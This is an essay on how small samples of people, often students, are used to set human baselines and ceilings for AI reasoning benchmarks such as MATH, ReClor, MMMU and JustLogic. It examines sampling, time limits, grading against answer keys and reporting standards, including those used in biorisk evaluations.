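# Human baselines from small samples: can a few students' scores set the ceiling for a reasoning benchmark?

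## How a few people's scores become a human baseline

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare them. A person or a program grades each response against an answer key, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score that people reach under stated conditions, which readers can compare with the models' scores. This baseline often comes from only four to six people, many of them students, who saw only a small sample of the items.

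*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high school mathematics competitions, with 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. In one problem, a boy has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. The answer key gives 7. A program compares a model's final answer with the key and ignores harmless differences in format, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

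The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3.0 and 6.9 percent of the mathematics problems they were given. Scores this low could mean that the problems are too hard for almost anyone, that they are badly posed, or that the models are poor at mathematics. If students can solve most of the problems, the first two explanations look weak.

Some human scores are meant only as a rough guide. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people do on benchmarks of questions about images, compared its own measurements with the published human scores for three such benchmarks and concluded that the published scores were meant only to show that the tasks were solvable. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of cognitive abilities such as judging one's own knowledge, included human scores as an "intuitive reference point" for reading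 the models' results.

Readers tend to put more weight on the number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, expresses each year's best model score on eleven benchmarks, including MATH, as a percentage of the human baseline. A score of 105 percent means that a model did 5 percent better than people. Because the baseline is the divisor, any error in it carries over into every percentage computed from it. It is then easy to treat the human score as a ceiling, the highest score that a benchmark's authors or readers consider reachable.

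### The usual procedure

Researchers first choose which items people will see. The simplest way is to draw them at random. *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, drew 300 questions this way. Researchers can also stratify the sample: they sort the items into groups, by subject or difficulty, and draw from every group so that the small set resembles the large one. Li and colleagues used stratified sampling to cut 14,381 items to 153.

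Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that used 23 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The research group that organised it picked problems to suit the participants' backgrounds, which made the competition a better test of reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. But 70 percent of the chosen problems were at research level, compared with 40 percent of the whole benchmark, so a score on the 23 can't be applied directly to all 300.

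Researchers tend to test whoever is nearby. *MentisOculi* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, aimed only for an "upper bound" on human performance and tested five PhD students on the sliding-block game Rush Hour. Two of the five were first authors of the paper and already knew the task. The researchers also told everyone to answer as fast as possible so that response time could measure difficulty, which is an odd instruction if the aim is to find out how well people can do. Li and colleagues tested a broader group of twelve high school students, twelve PhD students and twelve engineers.

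The authors then decide how long people get and what they may consult. In a closed-book test, people work without textbooks, the internet or other reference material. In an open-book test, they may use some reference material, but what is allowed varies from study to study. The non-experts in *Quasar* (2017), an early question-answering dataset, could search a collection of short texts that came with the questions, while participants in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024) got a prepared summary of the relevant knowledge.

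Conditions like these can change a score substantially. Kang and colleagues had people answer the same 960 two-choice questions about images under four conditions. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9 percent right. When they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0 percent. The gap reached 24 points on one of the study's ten benchmarks. Of 20 models, 13 beat the human score from the 80-millisecond condition, and 6 of those also beat the score from the untimed one.

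Authors usually describe grading in a single line. They mark people's answers against the same key as the models' answers. This keeps the comparison even, but a participant who answers correctly loses the point wherever the key is wrong.

The last step is to combine several scores into one. The five annotators for *PsycheMME* each answered all 300 questions and got between 253 and 260 right. Together they got 1,279 out of 1,500, or 85.27 percent, and the best annotator scored less than two points higher. When scores are this close, it hardly matters whether the baseline is the mean or the best score. On harder material, people's scores can differ much more, and the choice matters. Li and colleagues reported a mean for each of their groups: 66.7 for the engineers, 65.8 for the PhD students and 62.7 for the high school students.

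Readers often cannot retrace these steps. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 image-question benchmarks and found no human baseline in 52. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of people who produced it, and only one stated a time limit. They add that this is a gap in documentation, and that the studies themselves may have been well run. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report evaluations of their models, a developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and their working conditions. The developer should also justify the human figure if it is neither a mean nor the same kind of statistic as the model's.

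### Why the samples are small

Time is the first reason. The 153 items that Li and colleagues selected took each participant up to five hours. At that pace, all 14,381 items would take about 470 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks, which Li and colleagues reasonably called infeasible. At 20 problems an hour, the MATH test set would take one person 250 hours.

Large studies are feasible when each item takes only moments. Kang and colleagues collected 35,136 responses from 153 people, and paid their main online group $14 an hour. Hard items need experts, who are scarce and charge more. METR is an organisation that compares AI systems with people by how long tasks take a person. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Rein said that METR has fewer human baselines for its longer tasks because these need people with more specialised skills, who cost more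 and fail more often. Failed attempts still cost money. Rein roughly recalled that the baselines for METR's main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

Epoch AI brought together about forty people, mostly strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, for four and a half hours. It paid prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the winning teams and $150 to each of the other participants. This produced eight team scores on 23 problems. Most benchmark authors don't have that budget, and testing a few nearby PhD students costs much less.

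### The MATH study

Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 problems at random from the 5,000 in the test set, which is 0.4 percent of it, and gave them to six university students. Each student had one hour, or three minutes a problem, and had to do all calculations by hand. The authors acknowledged that these limits were artificial. They described each participant in a few words:

| Participant | Correct out of 20 | Percent |
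|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 | 40 |
| Ambivalent toward mathematics | 13 | 65 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75 |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, attended the USAMO several times | 18 | 90 |
| Three-time IMO gold medallist | 18 | 90 |

The AMC 10 is an American high school competition, the USAMO is the national olympiad and the IMO is the international one. MATH takes some of its problems from the AMC 10, so at least one of the top scorers had trained on very similar material and may have seen some of the 20 problems before. The gold medallist missed two problems, both because of small arithmetic errors.

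This was not an open-book study. Hendrycks and colleagues mention no textbooks or internet access, and the rule about hand calculation suggests that participants had neither.

The six scores add up to 86 out of 120, a mean of 71.7 percent, which the paper does not report. The body of the paper lists all six scores, but the introduction mentions only two: a computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics got about 40 percent, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 90. A hurried reader will remember "40 to 90 percent", which sounds like the spread of a population but rests on one person at each end. The introduction omits the other student who scored 18 out of 20 and the three in the middle. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so one more slip would have lowered the medallist's score to 85, and a different student who dislikes mathematics could have given the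 range a very different lower end.

All six people worked on the same 20 problems, so recruiting more of them would have provided no information about the other 4,980. If those 20 happened to be easier than the rest, all six people had an easier test. Even for one person, 18 out of 20 is an imprecise measurement. Its 95 percent interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples, is about 70 to 97 percent.

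The MATH chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* nevertheless has a line at 90 percent, the score of the two best students, labelled as the human baseline. The report notes that AI systems finally crossed this line, with OpenAI's o3-mini reaching 97.9 percent in January 2025. That score is 109 percent of the baseline, but it would be 137 percent if the baseline were the mean of the six students.

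Hendrycks and colleagues offered their study only as a "rough but informative" comparison to human-level performance. Two later papers repeat the phrase. *FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of financial calculation, uses it to introduce a test of four people on 50 random items. *MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, uses it for a test of five people on 120 items. These two papers share a first and a last author, so the repetition is partly one group's habit. But *FinanceMATH* cites MATH and has recognisably the same design, with an open-book round added, so the practice seems to have been passed on with the phrase. The later papers also replace MATH's "comparison" with an "estimate" of human-level performance, which is a stronger claim to base on four or five people.

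There are three views on what a few students' scores show about the best an expert could do. One is that the ceiling is 100 percent whatever the students scored, since an expert could in theory solve everything "given enough time", as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves remark. Another is that the target should be the score people actually reached, because nobody has shown that a higher one is possible under the same conditions. A third is that so small a sample sets no ceiling and supports at most an "indicative" comparison, like the one Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew in *JustLogic* from 18 people who answered seven logic questions each.

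## The view that the ceiling is 100 percent

The case for 100 percent starts from the questions and leaves out the people who happened to answer them. If a class of seven-year-olds averages 63 percent on a multiplication quiz, nobody concludes that 63 percent is the best anyone could do. Seven times eight is 56, a child who wrote 54 made a mistake, and another child could get it right. On this view a reasoning benchmark is just a harder quiz. The argument goes like this:

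1. Every item has one correct answer, though there may be several ways to write it.
2. An expert who has enough time and makes no mistakes will find that answer.
3. The answer key gives the correct answer to every item, and the grader accepts it however the expert writes it.
4. Therefore, an expert who has enough time and makes no mistakes will score 100 percent.

The conclusion that the ceiling is 100 percent follows from premises that include no test scores, so it would hold however many students had been tested, even if there were none. It also doesn't depend on how scores are summarized, whereas the human baseline for MATH changes depending on whether it is the best students' score or the mean of all six students' scores.

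A score of 100 percent can be the right target for a perfect reasoner even if no person ever reaches it. None of the six students got everything right, but perfect scores would be rare even among people able to solve every problem, because people make slips. The gold medallist missed two of the 20 problems, and someone who slips at random at that rate has only a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 right. Someone who slips on one problem in a thousand would average 99.9 percent on the 5,000 test problems and still have less than a 1 percent chance of a perfect score.

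### Where the 100 comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues write that expert performance on MATH is "theoretically 100% given enough time". Their evidence is that the medallist's two errors were arithmetic slips. This supports their view, because a person who slips in a calculation has usually seen how to solve the problem. By their account, then, no problem in the sample was beyond the medallist. But the evidence comes from one person and 20 problems, and they don't explain the two errors by the other student who scored 18 out of 20.

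The format of MATH also supports this view. Its answers are numbers or expressions, and its authors set rules for writing them (probabilities, for example, are simplified fractions), so each problem has a single correct final answer. They say the grading program's rules cover "nearly all" of the equivalent ways to write an answer, so in rare cases a correct solver could still lose a point.

The other clear statement of this view is a row in a results table in *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced a benchmark of 6,138 multiple-choice questions about short arguments. About 91 percent come from actual GMAT and LSAT exams, which are used for admission to American business and law schools, and the rest come from practice exams. In one question, drivers who always use their headlights have fewer collisions, but laws requiring everyone to do so don't reduce collisions.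 The solver must pick the option that best explains this, which is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to.

Yu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test set and gave ten each to ten graduate students, who averaged 63.0 percent. Each question has four options, so students would get about that score if they solved half of the questions and guessed the rest. The next row of the table lists "ceiling performance" as 100 percent. Yu and colleagues set this ceiling without measuring it, on the grounds that the dataset contains no ambiguous questions.

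Yu and colleagues also split the test set into an "easy" part, which language models could answer from the options alone without reading the argument, and a "hard" part with the remaining questions. The students got 57.1 percent on the easy questions and 67.2 percent on the hard ones, which fits 24 right out of 42 and 39 right out of 58. They suggest that the difference may come from the small number of participants. The ceiling row has 100 for both parts, as it must if the ceiling is based on the questions rather than the students' scores.

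The argument for a 100 percent ceiling relies mainly on where the questions come from. Professional exam writers have a strong incentive to write questions with one defensible answer, and the two changes that Yu and colleagues describe could hardly have damaged the questions. They shuffled the five original options and deleted one wrong option at random, and the best of the five is still the best of the remaining four, whatever their order. Yu and colleagues also read the whole test set to sort it into 17 types of question, but that isn't the same as solving each question and comparing the result with the key.

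The ReClor paper describes one option in each question as "right/most suitable", which is a weaker claim than calling it the only correct answer. The headlights question asks which option *most* helps to explain the facts, so the solver has to compare four explanations, and two careful people might rank them differently. A sum in MATH doesn't require that kind of judgment, so the premise that each item has one correct answer is safer for MATH than for ReClor.

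Some outside evidence suggests that LSAT questions have answers a good enough solver can find. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a language model scored 180, the top score. The paper also claims that even the strongest people fall short of 180, citing a median of 174 among students admitted to Harvard Law School. But half of those students scored 174 or more, and the median can't show whether any of them reached 180. The model's result is better evidence that the questions can be answered, though it covers a single exam and ReClor draws on a great many.

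Later authors copied the 100 but changed its meaning. In *GLoRE*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) combined 12 logical reasoning datasets, including ReClor. They list ReClor's 100 as the "Human Ceiling" and say their human figures are the average and peak performance of participants. That is wrong for ReClor, because its 100 was an assumption about the questions rather than a participant's score. *Logic Agent* (2024) repeats the label and the 100. The same table lists 99 for LogiQA22, which apparently comes from a real test in which five *GLoRE* co-authors answered 150 questions. The table does not show which number was assumed and which was measured.

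Still, it was useful to print the 100, because otherwise the only human figure for ReClor would be 63.0, and readers might take that for the ceiling. *Logiformer* (2022), which introduced a model for questions of this kind, reported that the model had beaten human performance by half a point, although it still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Liu and colleagues later measured 93.76 percent for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on ReClor's 500 validation questions, which shows that 63 percent was not close to a ceiling.

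### How much the time limit explains

The condition "given enough time" matters a great deal in the MATH version of the argument, because the six students had three minutes a problem. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence inferred from their scores that most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasts, disagreed in a forum comment after downloading the dataset and finding that many of the problems, perhaps most, needed only a standard method and some calculation. Barnett suggested that the students' scores of 40 to 90 percent may have reflected the time limit more than the difficulty of the problems.

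Barnett had a stake in how hard MATH was. In 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of seven AI milestones, including a score above 90 percent on MATH, would arrive by 2026. Barnett looked through the problems only after a sudden jump in the models' scores had put the bet in danger, and conceded the bet in March 2023. In a retrospective comment under the offer, Barnett estimated that about 80 percent of MATH was "plug-and-chug". By that estimate, a solver who can do all of those problems and half of the rest gets about 90 percent.

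Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, write that most of the same problems cannot be solved by a straightforward use of ordinary school mathematics. Barnett's 80 percent is one reader's impression, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't give a count either. If Barnett is roughly right, about 16 of the 20 problems in the student test were routine, yet the participant who dislikes mathematics solved only eight. Either that participant ran out of time in the one-hour test, or some people don't find routine the problems that Barnett does.

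Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes the time limits in contests for advanced high school students as "especially binding" for people, who have to spot the right approach quickly. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose announcement appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, estimated that top humans need about one minute for a MATH problem, a third of the time the medallist had. But he estimated ten minutes for a problem from the AIME, a harder competition that supplies some of the most difficult problems in MATH. Even a very strong student may therefore have had to hurry over a few problems, with little time left to check the arithmetic.

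The time limit can't explain everything, because all six students had the same hour and their scores ran from 8 to 18. Some were faster, but some surely also knew more. I wouldn't rely on my interpretation without a test, which is easy to describe.

An untimed study would need problems that its participants hadn't seen. The researchers would randomly assign half the participants to have three minutes a problem and let the other half take as long as they liked. Both groups would need the same rules on books and calculators, or the study couldn't separate the effect of extra time from that of extra help. If ordinary students without a time limit scored close to 90 percent, Barnett would be right. If they did little better than the timed students, the problems themselves would be hard for them.

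The claim about experts needs stronger evidence. Experts would have to miss almost no problems, and someone would have to confirm that the few misses came from slips or faulty items rather than from problems the experts couldn't solve. Twenty problems would be far too few, because an expert who got all 20 right would still have a 95 percent interval from 84 to 100 percent. Raising the lower end to 99 percent would take about 380 problems without a miss, which is 19 hours of work even at three minutes each.

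The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how long "enough time" is. Otherwise, when an expert fails after two hours, a defender of the view can always reply that the expert would have succeeded with three, and no result could count against the claim.

### What models later scored on MATH

Models provide a different kind of evidence because they can work through hundreds of problems without getting tired. The best model score rose from about 7 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2022. Professional-grade forecasters had expected about 13 percent by then, according to Planned Obsolescence.

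The latest figures come from two companies that test models independently, each on 500 problems from MATH. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 first with 99.4 percent, equivalent to three wrong answers, followed by o3 and Grok 3 mini Reasoning with 99.2. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which uses the company's own selection of problems, lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2 and GPT-5 with 96.0. All of these models date from 2025. Vals AI has stopped running its test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish between them.

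These results show that 90 percent, the best score among the students, was not the ceiling on MATH, because a solver has exceeded it by working the problems out. The medallist lost points through their own mistakes, and a solver who makes fewer mistakes scores higher.

Models also make careless mistakes. Vals AI shows a model's attempt at a trigonometry problem, in which the model correctly reduced the question to a sum of three numbers, about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It gave their total as roughly 8 instead of 9, and so answered 11 instead of 12. The grader rightly marked this wrong. The problem has a valid answer, so the lost point is not evidence of a ceiling below 100 percent.

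But extrapolating from 90 and 99.4 to 100 would be a mistake. GPT-5 missed the equivalent of three problems in one test and 20 in the other. The two companies used different selections of problems, and their prompts, grading and model settings may have differed too, so some of the lost points may have little to do with mathematics. Epoch AI, which tests models on the 1,324 hardest problems in the test set, gives no credit for even a correct answer if it isn't on a final line in the required form.

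The last few misses matter most here because they may reflect errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on three problems in 500, a perfect solver would score only 99.4 percent. Three ordinary slips with a correct key would give the same score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Even a score of 500 out of 500 wouldn't prove that the whole test set is sound. If 28 of its 5,000 problems were faulty, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

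Memorisation makes high scores even harder to interpret. MATH has been public since 2021, and Vals AI warns that models may have trained on the test problems. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that has memorised it gets the point and a solver who works out the correct answer does not. A model could therefore, in principle, score higher than a perfect reasoner, and a score of 100 might be evidence of memorisation.

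This view depends on every item being clear and every answer in the answer key being correct. One bad item would put 100 percent out of reach even for someone who reasons perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that both conditions hold when they speak of experts with enough time. Yu and colleagues assert only that the items are clear, when they write that they left out ambiguous questions. Someone has to check the items themselves, because students' and models' scores are both graded against the key that is in question.

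## The view that the target is what people actually score

Readers who don't trust an answer key can compare a model with people who took the same test instead of with a perfect score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. So o3's score, which looks low out of 100, was about twice the experts' average.

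A measured target has other advantages. Somebody has already reached it, and people lose points to an overly strict grader just as models do.

Faulty items also do less damage to the comparison. Suppose the answer key is wrong on five of a benchmark's 100 items. A perfect reasoner scores 95 and seems to have made five mistakes. A person who solves nine items in ten scores about 85.5, because the faulty items lower that person's score too. The perfect reasoner leads by 9.5 points, close to the 10-point lead it would have with a correct key. This works only if the model hasn't memorised the wrong answers.

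A human score puts a lower limit on the ceiling. If someone scored 82 percent, the ceiling is at least 82 percent and may be much higher. The human scores on MATH and ReClor were reasonable targets only until models passed them. Anyone who sets the target at what people actually score has to raise it whenever a solver fairly beats it.

### College seniors as experts

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested 90 college seniors, far more than the six people who took the MATH test. The benchmark has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, from art and business to medicine and engineering. The questions combine text with images such as diagrams, sheet music and chemical structures. There were three seniors for each subject, and each answered 30 questions in their own subject. Together they covered 900 questions, and they could consult their textbooks.

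The results table lists a "worst", a "medium" and a "best" expert, with scores of 76.2, 82.6 and 88.6 percent. The strongest models at the time, GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra, scored 56 and 59 percent, well below even the worst expert.

Each of the three figures combines the scores of students from all 30 subjects, because each student answered only 30 of the 900 questions. The "best expert" figure of 88.6 percent is presumably the combined score of the top student in each subject. No individual has shown that this score is possible, and anyone who matched it would need to be as good at medicine as the top medical student and as good at art as the top art student. A panel's combined score may still be a fair standard for a model that is supposed to know every subject.

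The word "expert" also needs care. Yue and colleagues wanted to track progress toward "Expert AGI", which other researchers had defined as an AI system that performs at the "90th percentile of skilled adults" or better across a broad range of tasks. They chose college exams because these test adults who specialise in a subject. Seniors are a sensible group to test, since the exams are written for people like them. But most readers would take a medical expert to be a practising doctor. A doctor might do better than a student on questions about patients and worse on textbook details last needed at the age of 20, so it isn't obvious whether testing doctors would raise or lower the score.

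Yue and colleagues caution that no score on their benchmark corresponds directly to the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Three people per subject are also too few to locate that percentile. If the three were drawn at random from a field's skilled adults, there would be a 73 percent chance that none of them was in the top tenth. "Final-year students with textbooks" would have been a more accurate label than "experts".

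### Human scores for a test that nobody took

A year later, many of the same researchers made the benchmark harder in *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the image and raised the usual number of options from four to ten. They also made a second version of every question as a screenshot or photo, with the text inside the picture. The new benchmark has 1,730 questions in each format.

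The researchers decided that a new human study would take too much time and money, so they estimated the human scores from the 2023 answers. The students had been told to write out their working. If a student had written none, the researchers replaced the student's answer with one of the new options, picked at random, and recalculated the score. The estimates were 73.0, 80.8 and 85.4 percent, between 1.8 and 3.2 points below the original scores.

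Six extra options probably affect even students who work a problem out, although the method assumes they don't. Suppose the original four options are 12, 20, 31 and 40, and a student makes a mistake and gets 14. Because 14 isn't listed, the student knows something has gone wrong and tries again. If 14 is one of the six new options, the student doesn't notice the mistake and picks it.

The researchers also assumed that people would do equally well on the screenshots, which is why the human scores for the two versions are identical to the decimal. The assumption is plausible, since most adults can read a screenshot. But the students had seen only 900 questions, so at least 830 of the 1,730 had no human answers.

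GPT-4o's score fell from 69.1 percent on the original benchmark to 54.0 on the new one with ten options, while the medium human score fell from 82.6 to an estimated 80.8. The gap between them roughly doubled, from 13.5 points to 26.8, but only the model had taken the new test. The human estimates may well be close to the truth. But the best reason for preferring a human score to 100 percent as the target was that someone had reached it, and that reason doesn't apply to an estimated score.

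### One engineer and 60 questions

*FactoryBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 69,691 questions about sensor readings from industrial robots. Level 1 asks what a robot is doing, and level 2 asks how an event such as a collision affects it. Level 3 asks about things that didn't happen, such as what the force on a joint would have been if the operator had entered the wrong weight for the load. Level 4 asks for a diagnosis and a repair.

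One robotics expert answered 60 items from the first three levels. The expert could use any analysis tool but could not ask a language model for answers, and wrote a few Python programs to help. The work took two working days. The benchmark's program graded the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit for some formats.

| Level | Items | Expert | Best model on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.962 | 0.712 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
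| 2 | 37 | 0.980 | 0.662 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| 3 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.675 (DeepSeek V3.2) |

On levels 1 and 2, the expert found nearly all of the answers in the same sensor readings the models were given, so missing information doesn't explain the models' low scores. A target of 100 makes sense only if the readings contain the answers, and the expert's work is evidence that they do. The comparison isn't quite even, since the expert had tools and the models in the table had none.

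On level 3, a target of 100 would suggest that DeepSeek V3.2 still had about a third of the way to go. The expert did no better and got only three of the ten items completely right. The researchers blame a lack of tools for this kind of prediction, but the limitations they list suggest another explanation. They got the stored answers by rerunning the robot three to five times with the fault added and keeping the run that began most like the original. Two real runs never begin in exactly the same way, so even a perfect prediction could miss the stored answer. The expert's 0.625 reflects both problems, and they can't be separated using the score alone.

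Ten items are also very few. On the ten that the expert answered, DeepSeek V3.2 came first of five models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last. On the 712 level 3 items in the main evaluation, which adjusts scores for guessing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first of the same five and DeepSeek V3.2 came last. If a sample this small can swap the first and last models, it is weak evidence that the expert is no better than the models.

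The researchers lost the record of individual answers before publication, so nobody can check which items the expert missed. They have since released worked solutions to 102 items, with the code for each. These solutions help to show that the items can be solved, but *FactoryBench* makes clear that they are not a second human baseline, because they were checked as solutions and not graded as a test.

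### Physics contestants

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,586 problems from physics olympiad training materials. It reports a human baseline of 48.5 percent. The best of the 18 models tested, Grok-4.2, scored 33.7 percent.

The 48.5 percent figure is higher than the average student's score. Two or three students attempted each problem, and the researchers took the best score on each one and averaged those, so a problem counted as solved if any of the students solved it. The models didn't get the best of several attempts. The lead over Grok-4.2 would be smaller if it were based on a typical contestant's score.

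The students' working conditions varied too. Some answers are first attempts from old training records. For problems without such records, 15 more students worked closed-book with a calculator, for up to 45 minutes per problem. The researchers left out any problem that one of these students remembered seeing. The models had no calculator in the main test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points below the students on the full benchmark, and its score rose by 15 points when the researchers let it run Python code on 400 of the problems.

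Even so, the student baseline shows a pattern that a target of 100 would hide. Grok-4.2 scored 26.6 percent in electromagnetism and 25.4 in optics, so it was about equally far from 100 in both. The students scored 42.3 percent in electromagnetism, their weakest subject, and 57.3 in optics, their strongest. Grok-4.2 trailed them by about 16 points in electromagnetism and 32 in optics. Anyone trying to improve the model would want to know that optics problems are unusually hard for it but not for people.

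The same goes for difficulty ratings. The students' scores fell steadily from easy to hard, which suggests the ratings were right, even though most of the models did worse on the medium problems than on the hard ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the models' pattern to their training, which probably included many famous competition problems and fewer everyday practice ones.

### Baselines in safety decisions

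Human scores matter more when they help a company judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and describes the safeguards OpenAI built for them. The earlier *GPT-5 System Card* also treated gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in these areas.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores on four knowledge tests to those of experts with PhD-level training. The knowledge tests were one of three approaches SecureBio used, so its assessment did not depend on any single human score.

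The choice of statistic affects how alarming a result looks. On the virology test, o3 scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts when compared with each one on questions in that expert's speciality. SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that scored 52.0 percent, which put it in the 100th percentile of experts. A future model that scored 80 percent would be in the same percentile, because there is no higher one. At that point the raw score is more informative, because it shows how much of the test the model still gets wrong.

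Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have already passed the experts on most of the published multiple-choice tests of this kind. In early 2023 they were mostly still behind. Once a model is ahead, an expert baseline can confirm that it still is, but it can't show how much the next model has improved.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of a human score used as a threshold. A developer tests a model on laboratory troubleshooting, where science undergraduates average 60 percent. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60 will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, and that a higher score will lead to more testing. Suppose the model scores 55, which doesn't trigger more testing. If the developer had recruited weaker undergraduates who averaged 50, the same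 answers would have triggered it.

This is why the standard asks for so much detail about the people. For each requirement it sets a minimum and a fuller version that earns full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including the field of any experts | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the models' test |
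| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |

The developer's own report must include all of this, even if another group ran the human test years earlier. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, such as a stronger model's score or thresholds set by a panel of experts. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can fully meet it with a poor study if the report shows the study's faults.

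The standard is for tests in chemistry and biology, but it is a useful checklist for other tests too. By this standard, *FactoryBench* reports tools and time well but describes its only participant as "a robotics expert" without giving their qualifications. Xu and colleagues even specified the calculator model. They explained how they combined the scores, but not why they used the best answer to each problem.

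### Who gets recruited

The main objection to a measured target is that it depends on who takes the test. In the *MMMU* study, the human score on the same 900 questions ranged from 76.2 to 88.6 percent depending on which students were counted. A model that scored 80 would beat the "worst expert" but not the other two. If Xu and colleagues had tested ordinary physics students instead of trained contestants on the same problems, the human score might well have been below 33.7 percent, and they could have reported that Grok-4.2 was better than people at olympiad physics.

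Developers may also have reasons to prefer one group of test-takers over another. A company that wants to advertise a model's intelligence benefits from a weak human baseline. In a test of dangerous abilities, a weak baseline makes the model look more dangerous, so a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards benefits from recruiting top experts. Motivation also affects the baseline, because capable people score low when they are bored or in a hurry.

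Defenders of a measured target can reply that researchers can specify whom they recruit. "Human performance" is too vague to be a target, and it would be much better to use "the mean score of final-year physics students, recruited from at least five universities, working alone for up to 45 minutes a problem with a calculator and paid for correct answers". If someone recruits weaker people, they have measured a different target, and readers can see that from the description. Researchers should write the specification before they see any scores, because otherwise they could test several groups and publish the most convenient score.

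Defining the target as what a specified group actually scores is a good reply to the charge that the target is arbitrary, but it means a benchmark no longer has a single human target. There is one for final-year students, another for practising engineers and another for olympiad medallists, and a model can be above the first and below the last. A perfect reasoner could score higher than any of these groups, so a group's scores show clearly how a model compares with that group but don't establish the benchmark's ceiling.

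A specification also can't guarantee a stable score when only a few people are tested, since two groups of three could fit the same description and get quite different results. Recruiting a second group to the same specification would directly test whether the score holds. *MMMU-Pro* was a good opportunity to do this. Giving a few new seniors in each subject some of the old questions and some of the new ones would have shown how much the human score varies between groups and whether the extra options make the test harder for people.

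## The view that a small sample sets no ceiling, and the statistics behind it

Chen and colleagues changed their claim about how well people can do on JustLogic, a benchmark of 7,000 computer-generated logic puzzles. One puzzle has three premises: either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark; if relics are artifacts, fertilizers contain phosphorus; and if dogs can bark, fertilizers contain phosphorus. The solver must decide from the premises alone whether "fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true, false or uncertain. Here it is true, because it follows from either half of the first premise.

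The May 2025 version of the paper lists a human average of 73.0 percent and a "human ceiling" of 100. The best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 80.9, and the paper concludes that every model fell significantly short of the ceiling. The latest version reports the same two human figures but describes the 100 as the highest accuracy observed in the study, not an estimate of an upper bound on human performance.

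The study had 18 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Chen and colleagues made six fixed sets of seven puzzles and gave each set to three people. Every set had one puzzle of each size, from one reasoning step to seven. The human scores therefore cover 42 puzzles:

| Correct out of 7 | Participants |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
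| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 |

Four perfect scores out of 18 are limited evidence that people can solve every puzzle, because someone who can solve only 65 percent of such puzzles would still get seven out of seven about one time in 20. Chen and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 64.6 to 100 percent for a perfect score. Even that interval is generous, since these were the best four of 18 people and some of them were probably lucky.

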